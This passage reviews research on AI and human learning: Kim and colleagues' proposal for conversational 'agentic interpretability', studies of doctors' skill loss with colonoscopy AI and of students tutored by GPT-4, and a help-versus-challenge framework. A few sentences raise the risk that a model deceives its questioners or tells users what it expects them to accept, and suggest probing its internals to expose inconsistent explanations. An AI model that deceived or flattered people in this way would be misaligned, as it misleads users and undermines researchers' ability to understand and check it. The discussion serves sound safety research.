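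In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that language models teach people about the models themselves through conversation. The model takes the initiative, for instance by offering an unrequested clarification, and builds understanding over many exchanges. It also keeps track of what the user knows and misunderstands, while the user forms a better mental model of it. This may involve no more than using the user's earlier remarks, such as that she has never studied string theory.

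In one of their imagined examples, which continues the work with AlphaZero, a chess program that can talk finds out that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slower manoeuvres. It introduces a new concept through puzzles chosen for her and answers her questions. This would remedy a limitation Schut and colleagues see in their own study, where the grandmasters couldn't play a different move and ask how AlphaZero would respond.

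Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the approach may sacrifice completeness. A conversation covers only what the user asks about and what the model raises, so it can miss important behaviour. They think methods that directly examine a model's internal workings are better suited to high-stakes safety work, especially if the model may be deceptive, because this kind of teaching depends on the model's cooperation. They also warn that the model's picture of the user may change its behaviour in subtle, unwanted ways. For example, it might tell the user what it expects her to accept.

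As a partial remedy, they suggest that researchers question a model while altering its internal workings, much as surgeons talk to patients during brain surgery. A deceptive model would then have to keep its explanations consistent with evidence the researchers can see.

The approach is also hard to test. The user's replies determine what the model says next, so two people may get quite different lessons, and researchers can't easily repeat a lesson or isolate what made it work. The paper argues for a research programme and reports no experiment. A sensible test would measure whether people are better at predicting the model's behaviour in new cases after the conversation, since a fluent explanation can leave them confident but wrong.

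### When help weakens skill

People can also lose skill when they use a capable system. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied this in colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel in which doctors look for growths that may become cancerous. Four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that points out such growths on the screen, and doctors then did some examinations with it and some without. The researchers compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the system arrived and the three months after.

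Before the AI system was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 patients examined without AI (22.4 per cent). The detection rate without AI fell by about a fifth, among doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But the study was observational and had no comparison clinics where the system was never introduced. Differences in patients or workload might explain part of the fall, and three months is too short to show whether it lasts.

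Experiments with students can isolate the effect of AI help. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues had nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school practise mathematics in one of three ways and then take an exam without AI. The table gives scores relative to those of students who practised with only their books and notes.

| Help during practice | Score in practice | Score in the exam |
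|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Version designed to give hints | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Students with the ordinary chatbot often asked it for the answer, so they got less practice at the work the exam required. The other version used hints prepared with teachers and avoided giving the answer. This largely prevented the harm, but students' much better practice scores didn't lead to better exam results. A developer who measured only how well students did while using the system would have thought both versions succeeded.

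Harvard Business Review's *A Sports Analogy for Understanding Different Ways to Use AI* compares AI tools to steroids, which help now but do harm later; running shoes, which help only while people wear them; and a coach, who leaves them more capable. In a talk on the same theme, Jake Hofman of Microsoft Research described another experiment, which did find a benefit. People practised standardised maths problems and then took a test without help. Those who saw explanations from GPT-4 learnt more than those who saw only the correct answers, and the benefit was substantially larger when people tried each problem before consulting the model. Telling the model to act like a human tutor seemed to add a little, but the evidence for that was weaker.

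The two results are compatible, because Bastani's comparison group had books and notes, while Hofman's saw only answers. Together they suggest that people learn more when they try a problem first and the system then explains or gives hints, and less when it does the work for them. The grandmasters also attempted every puzzle before they saw AlphaZero's continuation.

It probably also matters whether people still work without the system. Professional Go players study with AI programs but can't consult them during official games, so every game exercises their own judgement and shows whether they have learnt anything. The colonoscopy system helped doctors while they worked, and those who expect it to mark a growth may search the screen less carefully, though the study didn't measure this.

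### Alternating between help and challenge

If easy help saves effort but weakens practice, a system could offer easy help at some times and practice at others, as Riva and Pedreschi proposed in 2026. In "predictability mode", the system behaves as the user expects, which builds trust and saves her effort. In "growth mode", it introduces challenges suited to her ability. She may become set in her habits if the system is too predictable, and may lose trust in it if it challenges her too much. Riva and Pedreschi describe the framework as "non-operational", so it doesn't give developers a rule for when to switch modes.

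The coin-toss chess game illustrates the trade-off such a rule would have to make. Move B was 2.5 percentage points better for the team than A, because the weak partner seldom found the right continuation after A. Suppose that ten games with A would teach her to find it half the time. The team would give up at most 2.5 percentage points in each of those games, or 25 in total. After that, A would win 67.5 per cent of the time, five points more than B, so the team would make up the loss within another five games. If she would meet such a position only twice more, teaching her wouldn't be worthwhile.

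If a doctor practiced on patients in a clinic, they would suffer from her mistakes. A hospital could avoid this by using growth mode on recorded examinations with known results. The doctor would mark what she sees before the system shows its answer, then find out at once whether she or the system had missed something.
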